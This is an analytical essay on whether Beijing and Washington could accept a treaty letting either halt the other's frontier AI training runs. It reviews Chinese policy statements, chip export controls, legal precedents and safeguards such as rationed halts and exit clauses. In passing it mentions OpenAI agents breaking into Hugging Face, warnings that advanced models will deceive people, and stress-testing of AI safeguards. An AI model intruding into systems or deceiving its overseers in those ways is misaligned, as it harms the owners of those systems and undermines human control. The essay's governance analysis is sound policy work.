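In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It also declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold others back. An American power to halt work at Chinese laboratories would be close to what the initiative opposes, unless China had agreed to it and held the same power over American laboratories.

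In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that mankind must be able to press the stop button "at critical moments", but he did not say who would press it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him along with many other Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty that has two governing members, chose statements that show a desire to cooperate, so its collection leaves out the passages about sovereignty.

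China followed the Initiative with an action plan in July 2025. According to the translation in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the plan renewed the call for a widely recognised safety framework but also urged countries to build computing power and data centres faster. The request was largely meant to help poorer countries. Still, the plan did not mention limits on large training runs, and it probably would have if the government were preparing to accept them.

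Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. A year later, President Xi announced that it had "come into being in Shanghai" (*Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He described it as a way to promote AI development and governance, especially for developing countries, and mentioned no power to restrain its members.

Xi also called in that speech for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems that would keep AI under human control. He then objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". Beijing could make the same objection if Washington halted a Chinese training run to protect American networks.

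Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cited Xinhua's account. The phrase does not specify which humans should have control, so each government could keep its own models under control, refuse the other any say over them, and still do what Xi asked.

### Why UN leadership does not threaten Chinese sovereignty

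China can support a leading role for the UN and still insist on sovereignty because the UN cannot force it to stop anything. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, and China can veto a binding order in the Security Council. Xi also wants the global framework to be "consensus-based". If that means every government must agree to a rule, any government can veto it.

Sovereign equality fits less well with an arrangement run by two powers. In June 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A treaty council of only the United States and China would be hard to defend in those terms. Trump, by contrast, prefers an arrangement run by the two powers.

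The difference in format may be manageable. On 28 September another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance while still asking for a central UN role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments could settle terms privately and then take them to the UN, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s.

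China might accept some majority voting if it expected to win the votes. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, along with cooperation centres for several regional groups, and many of their governments already side with China at the UN. In a council chosen from the whole UN membership, China could hope for a friendly majority like the one the United States had in 1946. But this is a guess about its interests, since Chinese officials have not proposed letting any vote bind China.

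### The reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Beijing had a chance to respond to the idea of slowing AI development, after Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed a slower pace. Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter restrictions on chips for China. He expected the restrictions to widen the American lead considerably over three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

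On 14 September Guo warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day the ministry said that AI needed true multilateralism and that a few countries or companies could not find a workable solution alone. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

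OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* concluded that China objects to an American company setting limits on the pace of AI development, but not to the limits themselves. The ministry's words are consistent with that reading, because Guo never defended racing ahead. But he did not endorse a slowdown either, and a government that wanted one could have said so while rejecting Amodei's terms.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lianhe Zaobao that some of Amodei's measures could be justified on security grounds, but that they would turn into competition policy if people judged them by whether they delayed Chinese progress. He thought the two countries could still start with limited, verifiable risks that neither wants.

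Chinese leaders also fear American models. The same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long warning that named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. UDN's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*, relaying The New York Times, lists four of his concerns: the security of Communist Party rule, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive information, and a worsening military contest.

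Beijing fears attacks on infrastructure, which gives it a reason to want a halt trigger over the run in Texas. But it also fears for Party rule, which makes it harder to agree on what the trigger should cover. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the ministry's concern that AI could cheaply produce persuasive, human-sounding text on an industrial scale and weaken the Party's position. A Chinese official might sincerely call a model dangerous because it wrote such text well, while an American official would consider the text free speech.

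Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read Chen's article as setting a red line before Xi's talks with Trump. He expects Beijing will not compromise on control of data or regime security, even for an international safety agreement. If he is right, China could more easily accept limits on the size of training runs than foreign inspectors who read its data.

### A shared scale for deciding when to stop

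The most specific Chinese idea about halts came at the end of September from Liu Chong, who heads a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). The think tank has ties to the ministry that Chen runs. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* describes the proposal, citing a report in the South China Morning Post.

Liu wants the United States and China to develop a common language for AI risk before they attempt comprehensive rules. They would agree on how much autonomy in a model is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk means that developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or share its models' parameters, the numbers that training produces.

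He prefers a system in which the response grows with the risk, because AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. His colleague Li is more open to such lines. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she suggests that a multilateral framework could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines around it. She would also have each side compete by innovating, without cutting the other's supply chains.

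Suppose the two governments adopt a five-level scale and agree that training stops at level four. On day 40 of the run in Texas, American testers rate the model at three and Chinese experts at four. Liu's proposal, as reported, has no rule for whose rating would count. If each government rates its own models, the run continues, and China has a stronger argument for stopping it but cannot veto it.

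The scale would still make a veto more feasible, because an agreed level four would define which runs a halt trigger covers. It would also make bad-faith complaints harder, since the accuser would have to cite a test result.

Inspectors could confirm that a run had stopped without seeing the model's parameters, but the rating would be less certain. Outside testers who can only question a model may miss abilities that appear only after further training or with unusual instructions. Because so many of the best American models are closed, Liu also thinks American companies should lead in disclosing risks, which would place more of the early burden on the United States.

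Liu does not speak for the government, and his article may have been meant to test the American reaction or may simply be his own opinion. But it is some evidence that people close to China's security services can discuss stopping a training run without treating the subject as an American trick.

### How China has responded to outside decisions

China has rejected a binding foreign ruling on a matter it considered vital. In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea. Both countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which members accept compulsory settlement of many disputes. In 2006 China had used an option in the convention to exclude certain subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities. It argued that the Philippine case was really about those subjects and about territory, which the convention does not cover.

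China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration or to name an arbitrator, so the president of the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg appointed one in its place. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction, and the five arbitrators decided that they had it over most of the claims. On 12 July 2016 they ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. The Chinese government called the award "null and void" and has kept its bases there, but it stayed in the convention.

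An AI treaty would invite the same dispute if it exempted military models and let a council decide which models were military. If the council ordered China to halt a training run it considered civilian, Beijing could reply that it had never agreed to let outsiders decide this, and could continue the run without leaving the treaty. It could not do so if its chips needed foreign signatures to run, which is a reason for China to refuse such chips.

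The United States responded in much the same way when it lost to Nicaragua, so the case is limited evidence about China in particular. China's record is better in trade, where it has accepted binding rulings as a member of the World Trade Organization.

China has also used its Security Council veto to punish governments over Taiwan, though it vetoes less often than the United States or Russia. In January 1997 it blocked the deployment of 155 military observers to oversee a ceasefire in Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, then allowed it ten days later. In February 1999 it vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. China said the country was stable enough. The force's mandate ended within days, and the war in neighbouring Kosovo soon drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into Macedonia.

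The force in Macedonia needed periodic approval, so a single refusal ended it. Under 30-day chip approvals, a single refusal could end a training run in the same way. American officials would expect China to use these approvals as leverage in a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese officials have seen that this method works, so they would have good reason to expect Washington to use it too.

### Chips, minerals and the power each side already has

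The United States already limits China's AI program without China's consent. Since October 2022, its export rules have required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, because foreign factories use American technology. Officials can block a sale by not issuing a licence, so China needs American consent to buy this hardware. The officials do not have to show that any particular model is dangerous.

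The rule of 16 November 2026 extended this power to chips in overseas data centres, which Washington considered a loophole, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* describes a large grey market in rentals of these chips.

American control over rented chips comes closer to a power to halt a training run than control over exported chips does. Suppose a Chinese company is 40 days into a 120-day run on Nvidia chips. If it owns the chips and keeps them in Guizhou, in southwest China, an American refusal to export more affects only its next purchase. If it rents them in Malaysia and a rule obliges the data centre to drop Chinese customers at once, the run stops then unless the company can move it elsewhere. Whether a rule has that effect depends on how it treats existing contracts.

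China has responded by restricting mineral exports. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets. That October it announced rules that would have covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and goods meant for advanced chips would have faced special scrutiny. It suspended the rules under a truce Trump and Xi reached soon afterwards. The truce ends in January 2027, according to AFP. Beijing has threatened to retaliate for the new chip rule, according to Nieuws.nl's *Xi wil meer AI-samenwerking en waarschuwt voor protectionisme*.

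These controls would not stop the run in Texas, because the chips are already there. They could raise the cost of the next data centre, but they would also hurt carmakers and other buyers outside the AI industry. China therefore has a crude way to retaliate against Washington for refusing chips, but no way to act directly on an American model. Both governments want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", as the analyst Lizzi C. Lee put it in AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

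A mutual veto would arguably appeal to China because US export controls already restrict its AI program in much the way a foreign veto would, while China has no say over American training. A mutual halt trigger would let Beijing directly stop training in the more advanced American program. A treaty would also require reasons for a halt and limit how long it could last, neither of which applies when the US refuses an export licence.

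A halt trigger would not replace the chip controls unless the treaty said so. China could end up short of chips and also facing a rival entitled to stop whatever training it still managed to do. China also has reason to be suspicious because Amodei put the slowdown and the chip restrictions in one essay, and Washington issued its latest rule in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official who was inclined to believe that the halt was about safety would have trouble convincing colleagues.

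For now, the suspicion seems likely to outweigh China's interest in trading, at least for any halt that Washington proposes while it is tightening the controls. That interest may also fade as China makes more of its own chips, because the American refusal would then harm it less.

China would probably also object to vetoes enforced through chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American legislators had proposed chips that could report their location. A chip that stopped working without an American signature would presumably alarm Beijing more than one that reported its location. Beijing might consider such a mechanism on chips that both countries made and could inspect, but no such chips exist.

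### Who could order a halt, and who could show that it had happened

Xi would face few of the legal obstacles that an American president would. The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, and it does not defy the Party leadership. Officials can also stop a company quickly. In November 2020 they halted Ant Group's share sale, worth about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start.

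It is less clear who would advise Xi that a run was dangerous. Asia Society found that China lacks a body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the result. Its analysts describe a system in which responsibility is split:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, clears generative AI services and requires security assessments from their developers.
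- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has growing influence over data centres and chips, but it focuses on industrial policy and not on model safety.
- The Foreign Ministry represents China in talks but cannot direct the agencies that oversee AI companies.
- The armed forces follow AI through their own channel.

China could most easily stop a deployment through the regulator's clearance system. But the 2023 rules behind that system cover services offered to the public and exempt a company's internal research and development, so stopping a training run would require a new rule or an order from the top leadership. Stopping a military run would require an order from Xi himself, who chairs the commission that commands the armed forces.

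Many leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and no government can withdraw the copies afterward. A useful Chinese halt on deployment would therefore have to come before release, which would conflict with a policy that Xi promotes. Beijing would also be reluctant to disrupt the use of Chinese models, which handled 56.7 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that passed through the AI marketplace OpenRouter in the first week of September, according to OhmyNews.

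Chinese technical bodies have started to build the missing skills. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency team issued the second version of a safety framework that grades risks and covers loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings such institutions together but does not test models itself. Asia Society finds that Chinese testers work less closely with AI companies than their American counterparts at CAISI do.

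Verification would be difficult even with better testers. Chinese companies have reportedly resisted the state's efforts to inventory their data, so officials may not know everything that goes on in a large laboratory. Foreign inspectors would also need exemptions from Chinese laws on state secrets and on sending data abroad. If China announced on day 40 that its run had stopped, the United States could check the claim only against what satellites and spies revealed about the site's electricity use. That might be enough for one very large data centre, but not for a run spread over several.

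### Chinese scientists who would go further

Some prominent Chinese scientists favour more restraint than their government does. Zeng Yi, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, he said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with him that February under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interviewer worked for People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, so the authorities at least tolerate the argument.

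Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. He and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua joined Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports what one of these meetings recommended. The scientists wanted red lines for AI systems, and any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators during training that their systems would not cross these lines, and governments would cooperate to keep the ability to shut systems down.

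This goes well beyond the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 plan, because it makes stopping an obligation and applies it to training. It is still not a foreign veto, because the regulators could all be national, and the scientists did not say what should happen if two governments disagreed about whether a system had crossed a line.

Company heads have been more cautious. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao 2026) notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both talked publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment as AI approaches human-level ability. Neither is known to have asked the government to slow the field down, though employees and executives of American companies have.

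None of the scientists has formal authority to negotiate, but they matter because the Foreign Ministry relies on outside experts and because officials who wanted a halt would need someone to explain the danger to Xi. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng joins the Chinese delegation to the AI dialogue.

### What Beijing might sign

China could readily accept a veto that let it block collective decisions, like the one it has in the Security Council. It might also agree to a shared scale of risk, with each government stopping its own training runs when they reached an agreed level. That would fit Liu's proposal and Xi's statements about human control, and Beijing would still judge its own models.

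China might accept a system in which several states had to agree to halt a training run, if the members were drawn from the whole UN and China expected some of them to be friendly. The United States would object to that membership. A smaller council with equal numbers of American and Chinese partners might suit both countries, but it would probably deadlock over any important run.

China would be unlikely to let the United States unilaterally stop a Chinese training run while American chip controls remain in force, even if China gained the same power over American runs. It would have better reasons than the United States to accept such an arrangement, but it is not confident that the United States would ever use its veto for safety reasons. A serious accident inside China might change its leaders' view of the danger, but if an American model caused the accident, they might conclude only that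 the American program needed to be stopped.

If Xi did change his mind, he could commit China much faster than any president could commit the United States. He could also reverse the decision just as easily, because no Chinese court or legislature would hold him to it. American negotiators would therefore want a halt that did not depend on his continued agreement, which would mean inspectors and locked chips, the parts of a foreign veto that Beijing has most reason to refuse.

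## Concessions that might change the answer

Washington and Beijing would probably each refuse to let the other unilaterally halt its training runs, but a treaty could make that power less dangerous by limiting how a state can use it. The treaty could also give each government a way out, or compensate it if a halt made it fall behind in AI development.

### Limits on the halt itself

A treaty could require the state that triggers a halt to pause its own large training runs as well. If China objected on day 40 of a training run in Texas, Chinese companies would have to stop every run above the same size until the Texas run resumed. China could then no longer catch up simply by objecting.

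Halting both programs mostly protects the leader. If the United States triggers the halt, both programs stop with the American one ahead, which is what China fears. A government could also wait to object until its own developers had finished a large training run and its rival was in the middle of one. The treaty could require that government to give up as many training days later as its rival lost, but a government that already had what it wanted might refuse.

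Each stop could also lapse after perhaps 30 days unless the objector won a vote to renew it. If the vote deadlocked, the run would resume, whereas under a consent requirement deadlock ends the run. An objector could get around the time limit by sending a second notice as soon as the first stop lapsed, so drafters would also have to limit the number of notices. With two a year, abusive halts could stop a country's training for at most 60 days annually. A notice that proved justified might not count toward the limit.

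Rationing halts could matter a great deal to the leader. In the race model extended to cover abusive halts, a leader that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent can accept an expected loss from abuse of only 4 percent of the agreement's value. If rationing limited the damage from abuse to a tenth of that value, the leader could join even if it thought abuse was almost 40 percent likely.

But a government might save its notices for the run it most wanted to delay, or have none left when a truly dangerous one began. The two sides might also not agree on the number of notices. In 1963 American negotiators wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

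An independent panel could test the objector's evidence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes some of the procedures this would need. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The technical body's own staff test models at secure sites. Other governments may learn which tests were run and see a summary of the results, but do not get the model. Under the draft, these tests are used to decide whether the treaty's limits need changing, and a panel judging a halt could work in much the same way.

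The difficulty is that a few weeks of testing may not establish much. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The experiment tested safeguards rather than abilities, but a panel assessing what an unfinished model can do would also have limited time and staff.

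Suppose one in ten challenged runs is dangerous, and a panel recognises 80 percent of dangerous runs but wrongly condemns 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 notices, the panel would uphold eight against dangerous runs and nine against safe ones, and would let two dangerous runs resume. The accused government could complain that most of the stops the panel upheld were mistakes, and the objector could complain about the two dangerous runs it missed.

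Exempting deployed systems would keep hospitals and banks running during a dispute, so a halt would do less harm and threatening one would be less useful as blackmail. But developers can use finished models to write code, design experiments and produce training data for the next model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more computing power could run more AI research assistants even under a cap on training. The exemption would therefore favour the United States for now. It would also put incidents like the Hugging Face break-in outside the veto.

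### Leaving the treaty

An exit clause addresses the fear of permanently losing control. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He bases the notice period on how fast companies can build data centres. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre to house them, the members would want to be free of their limits before it caught up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four.

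He notes that faster construction would change the calculation, and he assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchases. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, roughly 70 percent had longer ones.

Finke's treaty has no foreign veto, but in a treaty that had one, his clause would also limit how long a hostile halt could last. If China stopped the Texas run on day 40 and the United States gave notice the same day, the run could resume around day 160 and finish around day 240. Under the 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States could not resume the run until about day 405, and by then it would have had to give up its large chip clusters.

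The leader gains most from an easy exit because it has the better prospects outside the agreement. It could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a halt, and spend the four months preparing to race. The condition about extraordinary events would not restrain it much. The United States and the Soviet Union put similar words in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but when President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, Russia objected and couldn't stop him.

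Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years unless members had agreed on conditions for relaxing its limits or had extended it by two years. This protects a government from a permanent freeze. But he admits that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the last months to prepare for bigger training runs, and that companies would lobby hard over renewal.

If chips enforce the halt, the rules built into them would have to let a country leave by giving notice. Otherwise, as Aarne and Petrie point out, it could leave only by making ordinary chips again. No country now has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips.

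### Entering by stages

Governments could also begin with steps that cost them little. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in Appendix C of their draft, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying ways to verify an agreement.
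2. Officials open secure channels. Every year each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems, the hardware they use and where its data centres are. Each also warns the other before training runs and releases above an agreed size.
3. The two governments negotiate limits on training and research, and test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
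5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs, politics and security.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence under continuing safeguards.

By the end of November 2026, the two governments had only parts of the first two stages in place, mainly the incident channel and the understanding about military AI. Under the second stage, China would have known about the Texas run in advance and could have raised its fears about the power grid before the company spent anything on training.

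Staging lets each side learn how the other behaves before it takes a serious risk. But the ban, the inspectors' signatures and the council's vetoes all begin in the fourth stage, so the early stages postpone the hardest concession without making it smaller. The appendix gives no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next. The country in the lead could stop at the second stage and keep training, when the country behind would already have revealed its data centres. Drafters could add a rehearsal in which both countries paused one modest training run for two days and let inspectors confirm it. This would at least show whether the orders, locks and inspections worked.

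### A guaranteed seat, and what it achieved in the Senate

A government might accept a council's decisions more easily if it always had a seat and could block the decisions it feared most. The United States won similar terms in the negotiations over mining the deep seabed.

The 1982 UN law of the sea convention put an International Seabed Authority in charge of mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. President Reagan refused to sign it, partly because the United States had too little say in the Authority and other countries could change the mining rules without American consent. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began talks to meet the objections of industrial countries. The talks produced the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

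The 1994 agreement that amended the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves a seat on the International Seabed Authority's Council for the state that had the world's largest economy "on the date of entry into force of the Convention". According to UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment*, this gives the United States a permanent seat without naming the country. Because the wording fixes the date, China could not take the seat by overtaking the American economy later. The United States can claim the seat only by ratifying the convention.

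The United States would also gain several ways to block decisions. The Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so any member can stop them. Most other important decisions fail if a majority in any one of the Council's interest groups opposes them. The American group has four members, so Washington would need two partners to block a decision this way. But a mining project recommended by the Authority's technical commission goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every group, votes to reject it.

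An AI treaty could borrow all of this. It could reserve a seat for the country with the most AI chips on the day it takes effect. It could also let a halted training run resume once a technical panel had cleared it, unless a large majority in every bloc objected. Such terms favour whoever is ahead when the treaty is signed, and they could make it almost impossible to sustain a halt against a country with two reliable allies.

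President Clinton sent the convention and the new agreement to the Senate on 7 October 1994, according to the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994). A month later the Republicans won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, an opponent of the convention, took over the committee that considers treaties. The committee backed the convention in 2004 and again in 2007. But in 2012, 34 senators declared against it, just enough to defeat it, and the Senate has still not consented.

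The new terms had dealt with the Reagan administration's complaints about the seabed, but many senators had broader objections. They disliked paying royalties to an international body and letting foreign judges settle disputes, and a seat on the Council addressed neither objection. Other countries had rewritten the treaty to get an American signature, but the United States never ratified it. China would therefore have good reason to insist that its own concessions take effect only after the Senate had voted.

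The Senate's failure to approve the Law of the Sea Convention doesn't prove that concessions are useless. The United States could manage without the convention, because its navy already relied on the navigation rules as customary law and American law offered another route to seabed mining, whereas only an agreement could give it a legal right to stop a Chinese training run. But the convention asked far less of senators than a foreign veto over AI would, and its terms were about as favourable as an American negotiator could hope for.

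### Chips, markets and the World Trade Organization

The obvious concession to China would be access to American chips. Washington could license a fixed number of advanced chips every quarter for as long as China complied with the treaty's halts. This would ease China's worry about being short of chips and subject to halts at the same time, but it would also give away part of the computing advantage that keeps American companies ahead. Small instalments would limit each side's losses if China broke the agreement and kept the chips already delivered, or if the United States stopped deliveries in a dispute over Taiwan.

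China could also offer concessions, such as guaranteeing exports of rare earths or stopping its companies from training on the output of American models. In Aarne and Petrie's model, concessions like these can raise the value of the agreement to the leader until it prefers joining to racing.

The leader might also share its models. Aarne and Petrie imagine a country running its rival's best model privately on its own secure chips, without being able to copy the parameters or remove the safeguards. The owner could charge a market price but couldn't withdraw access later. If there were chips that both sides trusted, this would reduce China's fear of permanent inferiority. But Chinese developers could train their own models on the shared model's answers.

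A joint AI project would share benefits more fully, but Finke sees a risk in making an end to the limits depend on such a project. If the limits could be lifted only after a particular country joined, that country would gain another veto, because it could keep the limits in place by refusing.

China accepted demanding terms and binding outside rulings to gain economic access when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. The *Protocol on the Accession of the People's Republic of China* imposed terms that ordinary members did not face. Other members could review China's compliance every year for eight years and restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods for 12. For 15 years, they could also use a harsher method to calculate duties on Chinese goods sold abroad too cheaply.

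In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its limits on rare-earth exports, and it dropped its export quotas the following year. China could not block the ruling, because WTO rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them.

In return, China escaped something close to a consent requirement. Its normal tariff rates in the United States had depended on a waiver that the President had to renew each year, and Congress could vote to reject the renewal. After China joined the WTO, the United States made the rates permanent. China gave outsiders more authority over its trade laws, but it no longer faced an annual threat from a single rival. A treaty that replaced American chip controls with agreed rules might appeal to Beijing for the same reason.

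A trade ruling is much milder than a halt to an AI program, however, because WTO judges cannot shut down a factory. China has shown that it will accept outside judgment for a large enough economic reward, but its record provides little evidence of what it would accept when its security is at stake.

The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body, which has seven seats and needs consensus for every appointment. American officials complained that its judges had exceeded their powers, especially in rulings against American anti-dumping duties. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a new case, and the Biden administration continued the blockage. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the body cannot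 hear the appeal. In 2020 China, the European Union and others set up a substitute for cases among themselves.

If each member state had to approve new experts for a panel that judged AI halts, either power could block replacements until the current experts' terms ended and no one was left to rule on notices. Letting experts serve until someone replaced them would prevent this, but would also make a biased expert hard to remove.

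Their experience in the WTO left the American and Chinese governments with little trust in each other. In January 2018 American trade officials told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that failed to open the Chinese economy. Chinese officials can reply that China accepted binding rulings and the United States then disabled the WTO's appeals court.

### Promises from the country that is ahead

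Even with more chips, China would want to know what the United States might do with a lead preserved by a halt. Patell and Guest compare ways the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival.

They find that the penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its word. Spending money to look peaceful would not work, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it was dominant, and so would spend just as much. In their simplest model, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominance.

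One way to create such a penalty is to keep American chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. If an aggressive government valued dominance at only $1 trillion, the United States would have to place abroad the chips for about 46 one-gigawatt data centres, at $22 billion per data centre. Patell and Guest also worry that a country with overwhelming power could take its chips back by force, or be so rich by then that it no longer cared about losing them.

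The host could shut down a large part of the American program. The United States would have accepted a second foreign veto, on top of China's, to ease China's fear of the American lead.

Milder assurances are easier to arrange. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that its AI systems follow, appoint officials known for restraint, and tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons and covert operations. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Some could backfire, since a sudden change to the rules on autonomous weapons, for example, might lead other countries to suspect that American laboratories had made a secret breakthrough.

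China might still want a broader promise. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading country to promise only not to threaten others, because it could keep most of its technological gains. A lagging country would prefer a guarantee that no country gets too far ahead, because if it accepted the narrower promise and new weapons appeared ten years later, it might be too weak to bargain over them.

### How the safeguards weaken the halt

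Rationing a veto limits the protection it gives as well as the harm from abusing it. Suppose a treaty gives China two 30-day notices a year, and China uses both against the Texas run. The run stops on day 40, resumes on day 100 and finishes on day 180. If the Chinese complaint was dishonest, the United States has lost 60 days. If the model really can break into China's power grid, China has gained 60 days to repair its defences, and after that it can do nothing more under the treaty.

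Cheats can also exploit the other safeguards. A company could release a half-trained model to a few customers and claim the exemption for deployed systems. A government planning a forbidden run could give notice four months before it was ready to start. An objector that has to stop its own program as well might keep quiet about a danger it sincerely believes is real.

A panel is different because it can, in principle, shorten unjustified halts and lengthen justified ones. Better evidence would make a halt safer to accept and harder to evade, so improving the tests would probably help an agreement more than adding another way out of a halt. But the panel needs access that both governments would be reluctant to give, and it has to keep working after it has ruled against one of them.

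The two governments would therefore find it easiest to agree on a short stop with many exceptions. That would still be useful if inspectors could examine the model during the stop, or if the objector needed only a few weeks to protect itself. It would not be enough for someone who thinks the world needs years to make advanced AI safe.

### Accidents and a narrower lead

Events could change the governments' minds without any concession. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces everyone that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. Governments might then pause frontier research and permit only work they knew to be safe, loosening the rules as they learned more.

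Governments have reached agreements quickly after past scares. Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

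Neither the scare behind the nuclear test ban nor the one after Chernobyl led to a foreign veto. The test ban relied on each country's own instruments to detect cheating, and Chernobyl's neighbours gained the right to be told about an accident but not to close a reactor. The incidents of 2026 had a similar result on a smaller scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the US and China agreed on an incident channel in September, but Trump was still rejecting outside control in November.

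A worse accident might do more to persuade governments to accept a foreign veto, particularly if it killed people in both countries and investigators could show that the model had acted on its own. If criminals had misused the model instead, governments could respond with better policing and security. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. He also warns that if the limits were to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

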